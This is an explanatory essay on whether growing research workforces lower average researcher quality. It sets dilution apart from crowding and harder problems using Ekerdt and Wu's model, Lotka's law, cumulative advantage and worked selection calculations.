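# Does Rapid Growth in Research Workforces Lower the Quality of New Researchers, and Would Copying AI Models Avoid It?

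## Why output per researcher can fall when a workforce grows

When a country, field or organisation doubles its number of researchers, its discoveries may not double. The new researchers may be less able than those already there, which lowers average ability. This fall in average ability is *dilution*, which economists call a composition effect. Researchers may also crowd each other by duplicating work or waiting for the same instruments, and the problems still open may be harder than the ones already solved. Dilution is easy to confuse with crowding or harder problems because all three lower output per researcher.

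Research workforces have grown for decades. American universities awarded 8,773 research doctorates in 1958 and 58,131 in 2024, an average increase of 3.0% a year, according to *U.S. doctorate awards*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The number awarded in science and engineering rose by 65% between 2004 and 2024. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of employment in its average member country between 2015 and 2024. Its figures include managers and engineers who design and oversee research and development, as well as scientists. This growth may not continue. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) shows that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025, while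 total doctoral enrolment, most of it from earlier intakes, rose by 0.9%.

Companies can now also add research labour by running many copies of one capable AI model at once, all with the same underlying abilities. Would output then grow in proportion to the number of copies, or would it still grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to the quality of recruits?

### The average researcher and the marginal entrant

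Suppose a field has 100 researchers who make 10 findings each over a decade, or 1,000 in all. A funding programme then doubles the field, and the 100 newcomers make 6 findings each. The original researchers still make 10 each, so the total rises by 60% to 1,600, but the average output per researcher falls by a fifth to 8.

The newcomers in this example are *marginal entrants*, researchers who join only because the workforce expanded. Anyone deciding whether to expand needs to know their output, which the average doesn't show. A ministry that looked at the average of 8 and paid for another 100 places would expect 800 more findings. It would get 600 if the next recruits were like the last ones, and fewer if they were weaker. The expansion could still be worthwhile, depending on what the extra findings are worth, what the places cost, and what the entrants would have produced in other jobs.

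The economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, give the exact condition. If N researchers supply a total amount of ability Z, average ability is Z/N, and it falls during an expansion whenever

dZ/dN < Z/N,

that is, whenever the next person in has less ability than the present average. A student's grade average obeys the same rule.

This condition does not always hold, because people choose careers by comparing what they could do in each, and the best potential researcher may be even better at something else. Suppose Ana would produce 10 units a year in research and 8 in finance, Ben 6 in research and 7 in finance, and Carla 12 in research and 14 in finance. If a unit of work pays the same in both fields, only Ana becomes a researcher. If research pay then rises by 20%, Ben's research work is worth 7.2 against 7 in finance, and Carla's is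 worth 14.4 against 14, so both switch to research. Ben's move lowers average output per researcher, while Carla's raises it.

Whether growth dilutes a workforce therefore depends on whether the people at the margin are mostly like Ben or mostly like Carla. Ekerdt and Wu use a model of this kind, which goes back to the economist Andrew Roy in 1951. In their model, growth causes dilution when people with a comparative advantage in research (it is what they are relatively best at) also tend to have an absolute advantage (they are better at it than other people are). Selection into research is called *positive* when the people who enter are, on average, better at research than those who do not. Positive selection is plausible for research, but it has to be checked against data and need not hold in every field or period.

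### Three causes in one equation

Growth economists describe the production of knowledge with a short formula. In the version that allows for differences in ability, it is

new knowledge = A^φ × (N × average ability)^λ.

The supplement to the latest version of Ekerdt and Wu (2026) uses the same form, with a constant in front that sets the units.

A is the stock of existing knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists often use total factor productivity instead, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. N is the number of researchers. Multiplying N by average ability gives *effective research labour*. In the example above, 200 researchers with 80% of the original average ability are equivalent to 160 researchers with the original average ability.

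λ (lambda) is the *crowding exponent*, which describes how output responds to total research effort at one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies output by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, because some of the added researchers repeat or obstruct the work of others.

φ (phi) is the *knowledge exponent*, which describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. With a positive φ, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as when a new microscope or a proved theorem opens up further work. With a negative φ the easy discoveries have gone and each new one takes more effort; economists call this "fishing out".

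Dividing both sides by N gives output per researcher:

output per researcher = A^φ × (average ability)^λ × N^(λ−1).

There is one term for each cause. The table puts illustrative numbers into them, with λ at 0.75 and φ at −0.5.

| Cause | Term | Assumed change | Effect on output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker recruits (dilution) | (average ability)^λ | Average ability falls by 20% | −15% |
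| Crowding | N^(λ−1) | Headcount doubles | −16% |
| Harder problems | A^φ | Existing knowledge grows by half | −18% |

Together these changes cut output per researcher by 42%, so a field with twice the people makes only 16% more discoveries. Someone who knew only the headcount and the number of discoveries could calculate the 42% drop, but not how much each change contributed to it.

Studies that find falling research productivity across industries usually divide proportional growth, such as the yearly percentage rise in productivity or crop yields, by the number of researchers. On this measure, output per researcher can fall even when φ is positive. Once A has doubled, another 2% of growth takes twice as much new knowledge as before, but if φ is below 1, the larger stock of knowledge does not double how much each researcher discovers. Steady proportional growth then needs ever more research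 effort, although no researcher has become less able and each may be discovering as much as ever.

### Telling dilution from crowding

Weaker recruits and crowding both appear when a workforce grows, so their effects are hard to separate by looking at one expansion. But dilution from weaker recruits depends on the share of the population that does research, while crowding depends on the total amount of research effort.

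Ekerdt and Wu explain the difference between dilution and crowding with a thought experiment in which a country's population grows every year while the share of people in research stays constant. If ability has the same distribution in each generation, the country can recruit from the same part of that distribution every year, so the average ability of its researchers does not change and there is no dilution. But the number of researchers keeps rising, so if λ is below 1, the return to each additional researcher keeps falling. If the population instead shrinks while the number of researchers stays fixed, the share in research rises, and dilution can occur without added crowding.

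By Ekerdt and Wu's count, the number of US researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The increase combines a roughly 2.3-fold rise in that share with a 2.6-fold rise in the labour force. Only the rise in the share could dilute ability, but the whole increase could add to crowding.

Doctorates suggest a similar contrast over time. In the yearly table of NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*, the number of new doctorates tripled between 1960 and 1970, growing by roughly 10 to 15% in most years. It then stayed between 30,000 and 34,000 from 1971 to 1987. If dilution works as described, each new cohort should have been somewhat weaker than the one before during the 1960s, and the decline should have stopped soon after, especially as the larger post-war generations reached doctoral age.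 Crowding should have continued, because the total number of researchers kept rising as these large cohorts replaced the much smaller ones of the 1930s and 1940s, who were retiring.

Because dilution ends when the share stops rising, Ekerdt and Wu call it transitional, and they call the effects of λ and φ permanent. The algebra bears them out. For knowledge to grow at a constant percentage rate, the growth of effective research labour has to offset exactly the drag from φ being below 1. Once the share of researchers is constant, effective research labour grows only as fast as the population, at a rate n, and the long-run growth rate of knowledge is

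g = λn / (1 − φ).

Average ability does not appear in the formula for long-run growth, but φ does. With λ at 1 and population growth of 1% a year, a φ of 0.5 gives growth of 2% a year, and a φ of −2 gives 0.33%. An economist who measures research effort by headcount assumes constant ability, and so will attribute any fall in average ability to harder problems, estimate too low a φ, and forecast slower growth than the evidence supports. This is the main argument of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, whose latest estimate is that selection has halved the average ability of US researchers since 1960.

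The share should be measured against the pool that recruits actually come from. A single field can expand fast inside a national workforce that is not growing, and lower the average quality of its researchers by taking people from neighbouring fields who are less suited to it. A country that opens its universities to immigrants, or to people it used to exclude, enlarges the pool and may raise the share of its own population in research without lowering the standard.

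The effects of crowding and harder problems are difficult to separate in long-run data, since λ and φ both hold growth down in the same formula. In principle, timing can help separate them, because if half the researchers in a field stopped work tomorrow, crowding would ease at once but the remaining problems would be no easier.

### What the measures of research quality show

Testing for dilution requires some measure of ability, and every available measure picks up something else as well.

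Counts of papers measure quantity, which is a poor guide to quality, and they depend on who is still publishing. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles over three decades, found that the quality of a scientist's work declines steadily over the career. For the average researcher, a late-career article drew one-half to two-thirds fewer citations than an early one. The study also found that this decline is easy to miss because more able scientists publish for longer. Weinberg, a co-author, explained in the trade magazine Lab Manager that the least innovative researchers tend to drop out young.

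This matters for a growing workforce because an unusually large proportion of its members are beginners. Some are weak researchers who will soon leave, and they temporarily lower the average even if each cohort is as good as the last. But beginners are also at the most inventive stage of their careers, which raises the average. Comparing all active researchers in one year with all those in another mixes up both effects with any real change in ability. Comparing cohorts at the same career stage is much safer.

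Citations are a closer measure of quality, since they record whether other researchers used the work, but they also depend on fashion and the size of the field. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, observe that credit through citations should in principle follow the social value of research, but in practice may draw too many people into established fields. If so, a high citation count partly reflects how crowded a field is.

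Patents allow a more careful comparison. In their supplement, Ekerdt and Wu took US patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career and counted the citations each patent received in the decade after it was issued. They then compared inventors who were active in the same year but had started at different times, which largely removed the effects of conditions shared by everyone that year, including crowding and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Inventors who first patented in the 2000s scored about 30% lower on this measure than those who started in the 1980s. This result is consistent with dilution but does not establish it, because inventors who started later always have less experience in a given year, and Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that this could account for some of the gap. The gap would also be wider if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

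A researcher's pay is the price of a unit of ability multiplied by the researcher's ability, so average pay can rise while average ability falls. The same problem affects a common correction, which is to divide total research spending by average pay. Suppose 200 researchers have an average ability of 0.8 and a unit of ability costs $100,000. Spending is $16 million and average pay is $80,000, so the division gives the headcount of 200, while effective research labour is 160.

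Comparisons between people in the same labour market avoid this difficulty. Ekerdt and Wu found in a US survey of college graduates that people who moved out of research earned less than researchers who stayed. If the people most likely to move are those near the margin, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. The spread of earnings also helps, because in their model dilution changes pay inequality among researchers and crowding does not. The assumption about movers is the weak point, because some people leave research after a bad year, a poor match with an employer, or out of dislike for the work, and their pay is a poor measure of their research ability.

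Test scores are useful evidence because people take the tests before their careers begin, so neither crowding nor harder problems can affect the scores. Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test, in two US surveys that began following young people in 1979 and 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later survey. Other workers showed no such shift. Dilution would produce this pattern, but many scientists and engineers do no research. The test also does not measure research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The drop in scores could overstate or understate any drop in that skill, depending on how closely the two are correlated among people who score well enough to become researchers.

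## How unequally research output is spread among researchers

Counts of papers suggest that researchers are far from equally productive. Most authors publish once or twice, and a few publish dozens or even hundreds of times. Dilution would hardly matter if researchers were all about equally productive, because the newest recruits would add about as much as everyone else. It is harder to say how much of the inequality comes from ability, and only that part bears on how much weaker the next recruits are likely to be.

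### Lotka's law

In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the index entries for 6,891 chemists in *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all the chemistry published between 1907 and 1916. He included only chemists whose surnames began with A or B. He then did the same for 1,325 physicists in Felix Auerbach's short history of physics, which covered only outstanding contributions up to 1900.

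In both sets, the number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one paper, a pattern known as *Lotka's law*. The table compares the law with Lotka's data, scaled so that each column starts with 100 authors of a single paper.

| Papers per author | Lotka's law | Chemists, 1907–1916 | Physicists, to 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
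| 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 25 authors with two papers are a quarter as many as those with one paper, not a quarter of all authors. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so under the law 61% of all authors have one paper and 15% have two. In Lotka's data, the share with one paper was 58% in chemistry and 59% in physics. Auerbach had already left minor work out of the physics data, so the inequality there cannot come from some people publishing a lot of trivial papers.

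The law is only approximate. Lotka plotted his counts on logarithmic scales, where a power law becomes a straight line, and fitted slopes of 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, object that this method is unreliable by modern standards, and that Lotka excluded every chemist with more than 30 papers and every physicist with more than 17 from the fit. The 71 excluded chemists were about 1% of the total but had written a sixth of the papers. Lotka remarked in a footnote that there were somewhat more very prolific authors than his law predicted, but his table shows only four chemists with 100 or more papers, while the law implies about 42.

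Later counts vary, so the exponent of 2 in Lotka's law is a rough guide, though the lopsided shape is very common. Of the 23,767 brain concussion researchers covered in *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021), 70% had a single paper, while the fitted curve predicted 60%. In *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1977), Coile argued that others had wrongly reported that the law held in the humanities and in map librarianship.

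### Price's square root

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price went further in 1963 and proposed that half of all papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. Ten authors out of 100 would write half the papers, as would 100 out of 10,000. If he was right, when the number of authors in a field grows a hundredfold, the group that writes half its papers grows only tenfold.

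Lotka's data do not fit this. The square root of 6,891, the number of chemists, is 83, and the 83 most prolific chemists wrote about 18% of the papers. The top 600 or so wrote half. In physics, the top 36 authors accounted for 22% of the entries, and the top 180 or so accounted for half.

*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) states that Price's law can be derived from Lotka's, but the derivation needs an unrealistic assumption about the most prolific author. Let C be the number of authors with one paper. Under Lotka's law, C/n² authors have n papers each, so together they wrote C/n papers. If the most prolific author has M papers, the total is about C × ln M. Authors with more than √M papers wrote half of that total, and there are about C/√M of them. This is close to the square root of the number of authors only if M is comparable to the number of authors. One of Lotka's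 chemists would have had to publish thousands of papers in a decade, but the actual record was 346, by the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden. The mismatch gets worse as a field grows, because the number of authors can keep rising but there is a limit to what one person can write.

A fixed proportion of researchers describes the productive core better than the square root of their number. The top tenth of Lotka's chemists wrote 53% of the papers, and the top tenth of his physicists 44%. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, cite their earlier finding that the top tenth of Polish scientists produced about half of the country's research over three decades. If the proportion is fixed, the productive core grows as fast as the field, although the core of a large field may be less able than that of a small one.

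### Small advantages that multiply

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, offered an explanation for why output is so uneven even within a single laboratory. He argued that publishing a paper requires several abilities, such as finding a good problem (a part of research judgement), making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and writing it up. Failing at any one prevents the paper, so he multiplied these abilities together to estimate a researcher's output. With eight abilities, a researcher who is 10% better than a colleague at each produces 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times as much. One who is 50% better at each produces about 26 times as much.

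This account predicts that output is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. A lognormal distribution also has a long tail of very productive people, but the tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's.

In practice, lognormal and power-law distributions are hard to tell apart. Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst (2006) counted the papers of more than 3 million authors in a database of physics, electronics and computing. (Their paper, *Publish or Perish*, is not the biomedical study of the same name.) A lognormal curve fitted their data well, and so did two power laws joined together, with an exponent of 1.67 for most authors and 2.87 for the most prolific. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013)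 reports an approximate power law, with a warning that a lognormal might fit as well. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (2009) reports that output in six journals was lognormal for most authors, with a power-law tail above a cutoff.

The choice matters most for the most prolific authors. The usual measure of a power law's inequality is its *tail exponent*, θ (theta). The share of people above a level z is proportional to z to the power −θ, so a smaller θ means more inequality. Lotka's law corresponds to a θ of about 1, because adding up 1/n² over all values above some number gives roughly one divided by that number. Authors with more than 100 papers are then a tenth as common as authors with more than 10. The Warsaw physicists' exponent of 2.87 corresponds to a θ of about 1.9, which makes them only a little over 1% as common. If ability were distributed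 like output, θ would also determine how fast average ability falls as recruitment extends to less able people.

### Top performers tend to stay on top

Kwiek and Roszka studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021. They weighted each article by the standing of its journal, then identified the most productive tenth of scientists in each of 15 disciplines and five six-year periods. That tenth usually accounted for between a third and somewhat more than half of the weighted output. An article in a middling journal counted for less than a fifth of one in a top journal, so the weighting itself creates some of the concentration. They also gave every co-author full credit for an article, which favours people who work in large teams.

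The number of scientists in the Polish data rose nearly fivefold, from 19,234 in the first period to 91,717 in the last. The top tenth's share of output rose until the mid-2000s and then levelled off. Weaker recruits could explain this pattern, but so could a shift of funding towards established groups.

Researchers who publish the most at one stage of their careers tend to remain among the most prolific at the next. In *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, Kwiek and Szymula studied 320,564 scientists in 38 OECD countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. They ranked each scientist's output against that of others in the same discipline at three stages: years 5 to 14 of the career, years 15 to 24, and the most recent five years. By chance alone, 10% of the top tenth at one stage would have been in the top tenth at the stage before. The actual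 share was 52% for scientists in the top tenth at mid-career and 54% for those in the top tenth late in their careers.

Scientists rarely moved from one extreme to the other. Those who had risen from the bottom tenth made up 0.5% of the top group at mid-career and 1.4% late in the career. Those who had fallen from the top made up 0.3% and 0.7% of the bottom group at the same stages. In an earlier version of the study, with 324,463 scientists, Kwiek and Szymula divided them into fifths. From one career stage to the next, 60% of the top fifth stayed there, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Moves between the top and bottom fifths ranged from 1.1% to 2.8%.

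These figures cover only scientists who stayed in academia. They leave out people who published excellent work for ten years and then moved to industry, as well as people who struggled and gave up. At least among those who stayed, whatever makes some scientists more productive than others persists for decades.

### From unequal output to unequal ability

Ordinary luck cannot explain the spread in Lotka's data. His chemists averaged 3.3 papers each. If they had all been equally productive and each paper had been a matter of independent chance, the probability of any given chemist reaching 20 papers would have been less than one in a billion, but 172 of them did. Either the chemists differed in something that affected their output, or publishing some papers made it easier to publish more.

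Compounding luck can produce large inequalities between equally able scientists. Suppose two of them compete for a long series of grants by lottery. Each starts with one ticket, and the winner of each round gets an extra ticket for all later rounds. After many rounds, every division of the grants between them is equally likely, from none to all, and half the time the luckier scientist has at least three times as many as the other. Sociologists call this kind of process *cumulative advantage*: success brings money, assistants and reputation, which make further success more likely. Early leads also tend to last, so staying at the top is, on its own, weak evidence of ability.

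The rival explanation, called the "sacred spark", is that some scientists are much more able or more driven from the start. Kwiek and Roszka's review describes a way to tell the two explanations apart, which the sociologists Allison and Stewart proposed in 1974. Cumulative advantage should make scientists of the same generation more unequal as they get older, but it cannot explain differences among the youngest, who have had no time to accumulate advantages.

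There is some evidence for both. The Warsaw physicists followed cohorts of researchers who started publishing in the same year and stayed active for at least 18 years. The distribution of papers in each cohort was nearly exponential early on and had grown a long tail by the end, as cumulative advantage predicts. But in an exponential distribution, the top tenth of researchers already produce about a third of the papers. So output was quite unequal well before the long tail appeared, although some advantages may have built up in the first few years.

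Grants that researchers narrowly win or lose give more direct evidence of luck. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had scored just above or just below the cut-off for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research money as the losers, partly because the losers applied for grants less often. The study compared funding rather than discoveries, but funding pays for assistants and equipment.

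Assistants' work can add to a senior researcher's paper count. Abderhalden's 346 papers average one every eleven days, and Lotka, who credited each joint paper to its senior author alone, conceded that totals like this were "not the product of one person unassisted". No rule for dividing credit can show who had the ideas, but giant collaborations are not the main reason for the inequality. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* shows that output remains highly skewed after papers with fifty or more co-authors are removed.

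Output therefore exaggerates differences in ability. Suppose one researcher is twice as able as another and, for that reason, gets twice the staff and equipment. If output is proportional to both ability and resources, the abler researcher will produce four times as much, despite being only twice as able. Paper counts can also understate differences in ability, because they miss differences in the quality of papers. The persistence of top performers and the inequality among beginners make it unlikely that ability differs only slightly, but neither shows how large the differences are.

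### The Ortega debate

If a tenth of scientists do half the work, does science need all the others? The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought so, writing in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people, each doing a small and fairly mechanical task. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by looking at whose work physicists cited, and found that most of the references went to a small group of eminent physicists. Since most physicists seemed to contribute so little to important discoveries, the Coles tentatively suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

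Much of the criticism was about citations. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued in 1987 that scientists leave much of what they use uncited, so references are a poor test of whether ordinary work matters. In 2010, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff found some support for the Coles' view. Highly cited papers drew more on other highly cited papers than moderately cited ones did. But their study also relies on citations, so it does not answer the MacRobertses' objection. Citations also cannot show how much a leading scientist depends on other people's labour. Abderhalden could hardly have published so quickly without his co-workers, who got no credit for their joint papers under Lotka's way of counting.

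Even if most scientists contribute little, a funder who wanted fewer of them would have to know which ones to do without. Kwiek and Szymula's figures show how difficult that is. Nearly half of the scientists in the most productive tenth at mid-career had been outside the top tenth early in their careers. A funder who kept only the most productive 30% after the early-career stage would have lost 16% of that mid-career top tenth. Decisions about how many doctoral students to admit come years earlier, when there is much less evidence.

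Stephen Cole later moved away from the 1972 suggestion. In 1985 he and Meyer compared successive cohorts of young physicists hired by American universities as hiring shrank. The share of each cohort that went on to do well-cited work stayed about the same, so smaller cohorts produced fewer important contributors. If the universities had mainly been turning away their weakest candidates, that share should have risen.

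## What happens to average ability when recruits come from further down the distribution

If universities could rank every candidate correctly, each increase in intake would bring in weaker people. The fall in average ability would depend on how quickly ability declines below the level of existing researchers, and it can be calculated for any assumed distribution. Cole and Meyer's study of physicists gives reason to doubt that universities rank candidates this accurately, so the calculated fall is best treated as close to a worst case.

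### Recruiting from the top down

Suppose a country has a fixed population, and the ablest share s of it works in research. Suppose also that ability follows a *Pareto distribution*, a power law in which the share of people with ability above z is z^(−θ). The least able person has an ability of 1, and the tail exponent θ must be above 1 for average ability to be finite.

The cutoff is the ability level with exactly the share s above it. Setting z^(−θ) equal to s gives

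cutoff = s^(−1/θ).

In a Pareto distribution, the average ability of everyone above a cutoff is always θ/(θ−1) times the cutoff. (The density is θz^(−θ−1). Multiplying it by z, integrating upwards from a cutoff c and dividing by the share above c gives θc/(θ−1).) The last person recruited is exactly at the cutoff, so

ability of the marginal entrant = (θ−1)/θ × average ability.

Headcount is proportional to s and average ability to s^(−1/θ), so effective research labour, the product of the two, is proportional to

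s^(1−1/θ).

In a population of a million with θ at 2, the top 1% is 10,000 researchers, with an ability cutoff of 10 and an average ability of 20. If the country doubles its research workforce to 2%, the cutoff drops to 7.1 and the average to 14.1. Total ability rises from 200,000 to about 283,000. The 10,000 newcomers have an average ability of 8.3, or 41% of the original researchers' average.

| Tail exponent θ | Marginal entrant as share of average | Change in average when headcount doubles | Change in total |
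|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | −37% | +26% |
| 2 | 50% | −29% | +41% |
| 3 | 67% | −21% | +59% |
| 5 | 80% | −13% | +74% |

These percentages are the same whether research grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of the population or from 5% to 10%. Dilution is easy to mistake for crowding because both can produce the same output curve. If θ is 4 and researchers never get in each other's way, total output is proportional to headcount raised to the power 0.75, just as it would be with equally able researchers and a crowding exponent of 0.75. When both effects are present, the exponents multiply to give 0.56, and doubling the workforce raises output by only 48%.

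Adding up abilities in this way assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. Machlup (1962), in *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions*, wrote that it would sound preposterous to equate five hours of an ordinary inventor's time with one hour of Edison's, though he thought doing so could help in abstract arguments. If weaker researchers cannot solve some problems however long they work, the table overstates what the newcomers add on those problems.

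### Lotka's law as the extreme case

Lotka's law corresponds to a θ of 1, where the formulas break down. They imply that the marginal entrant has zero ability relative to the average and that doubling the workforce adds nothing, because the average includes a few hypothetical researchers of unlimited ability.

A real population has a best researcher, which sets a natural upper limit. With θ at 1, the second-best person has about half the ability of the best, the third-best a third, and so on. The total for the top N researchers, measured in units of the best one, is

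1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.58.

Total output therefore grows only roughly with the logarithm of headcount. Doubling the workforce from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers raises the sum from 7.49 to 8.18, or 9%. The second thousand researchers together add 0.69, which is less than the best researcher produces alone.

Zener (1970) fitted a Pareto law to the first six points of Lotka's publication data and got an even more extreme exponent, θ = 0.89. When θ is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling however many people join. With Zener's exponent, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers adds only about 5%.

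These figures are a poor basis for planning a research budget. Abderhalden, the most prolific of Lotka's 6,891 chemists, wrote about 1.5% of all the papers, but the series implies that he wrote more than a tenth. Output also exaggerates differences in ability. Suppose output is proportional to ability squared, as when abler researchers get proportionally more staff and equipment. Then a θ of 1 for output means a θ of 2 for ability, and doubling the workforce adds 41% to total ability instead of 9%. On the same assumption, the exponent of 1.87 that the Warsaw physicists' data imply for the most prolific authors would become about 3.7.

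Any exponent estimated from publications has a further limitation. The data cover people who already do research, but the next expansion will recruit people who don't. Extending the fitted curve below the present cutoff assumes that ability follows the same pattern there.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a logarithmic law for science as a whole in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher based the law on two trends: the resources going into science had grown exponentially, while the number of first-rate discoveries had grown linearly with time. Together, these trends imply that total discoveries are proportional to the logarithm of the resources invested. Rescher also stated the law as important knowledge growing with the logarithm of the volume of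 information.

Under the logarithmic law, a field with 1,000 units of information would need a million to double its knowledge. A review of Rescher's later book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that doubling knowledge requires four times the information, but that would be a square-root law.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) notes that Rescher's principle draws on an interpretation of Lotka's law. Both laws involve logarithms, but the Lotka calculation concerns yearly output, while Rescher's law concerns cumulative output. In the Lotka calculation, each doubling of the workforce raises yearly output by the same amount, so output still rises, though slowly. Under Rescher's law, cumulative output rises by the same amount with each doubling, so a workforce that doubles every 15 years makes no more first-rate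 discoveries per year than it did at the start. Dilution with a θ of 1 is too weak to produce that result by itself, so something else, such as harder problems, would have to account for the rest.

Wagner-Döbler tested the principle on publications in 19th-century mathematics and physics, comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. The logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. The higher the standard of quality, the more slowly the number of contributors who met it grew. Rescher calls this pattern "quality retardation", and his *Quality Retardation* (2006) describes higher-quality elites as both more exclusive and slower growing. However, the number of first-rate contributors gained for a given proportional increase in manpower fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler took as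 a sign that scientific progress is cyclical.

Rescher had cited a square-root rule he called Rousseau's law, which holds that a population of n people has about √n highly visible members. In *Rousseau's law*, Furner (2002) asked a mailing list of bibliometricians who had first credited Rousseau with the rule. He quoted the linguist George Zipf, who half a century earlier had been unable to find it in Rousseau's work.

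Weaker recruits are one possible explanation for what Wagner-Döbler found. If a field recruited strictly from the top of a fixed population, it would soon contain everyone capable of first-rate work, and further growth would add no more of them. The number of first-rate contributors would double with the size of the field if it recruited at random. The logarithmic and square-root patterns both lie between these extremes, so they are compatible with imperfect selection. They are also compatible with a growing population, or with historians reserving the label "first-rate" for a limited number of people per generation. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of such contributors is a good proxy for a field's progress.

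Rescher himself blamed the limits of instruments rather than the recruits. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), he argued that scientists exhaust the major findings within reach of one generation of instruments and must then build more powerful and more expensive ones. This fits particle physics well but mathematics badly, and Wagner-Döbler found no difference between the two fields on these measures, so instruments cannot be the whole explanation.

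Cotton-Barratt offers a more general account, in which a field contains many separate problems and the resources needed to solve them vary over several orders of magnitude. Researchers first solve the ones that need the fewest resources, so returns become roughly logarithmic even if every researcher is equally able. His example is new drugs, whose number in the United States has risen about linearly despite exponentially growing resources.

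The finding also depends on which output is counted. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in 19th-century mathematics when counting new formulas, theorems and axioms. Ordinary results apparently grew in proportion to the number of mathematicians, while the number of first-rate mathematicians grew more slowly.

### If ability is lognormal

Lognormal curves fit publication data about as well as power laws do, so we can repeat the doubling exercise with one. Suppose the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that someone one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as able as the median person. Researchers are again drawn strictly from the top of the distribution.

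| Share of population in research | Average ability (median person = 1) | Change in average | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 30.2 to 24.9 | −18% | +65% |
| 1% to 2% | 15.2 to 12.0 | −21% | +58% |
| 10% to 20% | 6.4 to 4.6 | −28% | +45% |

If ability is lognormally distributed, expanding the profession from 1% to 2% of the population has nearly the same effect on average ability as under a Pareto distribution with a θ of 3. But unlike in the Pareto case, the percentage fall isn't the same for every doubling. It is smaller for a small, highly selective profession than for one that already employs a tenth of the population, because a lognormal tail thins out faster at higher levels of ability. Researchers near a very high cutoff therefore differ proportionally less from one another.

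The assumed spread of ability matters more than the choice between the two curves. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, expanding recruitment from the top 1% to the top 2% lowers average ability by 11%.

### When recruiters see only a noisy signal

No university or laboratory sees ability directly. It sees grades, references, interviews and perhaps an early paper, all of which depend partly on luck and on things other than research ability. Suppose recruiters combine all this into a single score, also with a bell-curve distribution, and take the people with the highest scores. Let q be the correlation between the score and the logarithm of ability, and σ the standard deviation of that logarithm. Average ability among recruits, relative to the median person, is then

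e^(σ²/2) × Φ(qσ − k) / s,

where s is the share recruited and k is the score of the last recruit, in standard deviations above the mean (2.33 for the top 1% and 2.05 for the top 2%). Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The table uses a σ of 1.

| Quality of the score (q) | Average ability, top 1% to top 2% | Change in average | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 15.2 to 12.0 | −21% | +58% |
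| 0.5 | 5.6 to 5.0 | −11% | +77% |
| 0 (random) | 1.6 to 1.6 | 0% | +100% |

Expansion lowers average ability more when the original selection was better. Recruiters who choose well have already hired the best people, so the next recruits will be less able. If recruiters choose at random, the people they passed over are as able on average as those they hired, and so are the next recruits.

Perfect selection still produces a more able workforce. Its average ability after doubling is 12.0, more than twice the 5.6 that selection with a moderately good score gave before doubling. A large percentage fall can result from a very high starting standard, and an institution whose average never falls may be unable to tell its applicants apart.

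At least two things could explain Cole and Meyer's finding that the share of successful physicists stayed the same as hiring shrank. Hiring committees may have been unable to predict which candidates near the margin would succeed. Or many of the strongest candidates may have left physics as jobs became scarce, in which case the committees might have chosen quite well from a weaker pool.

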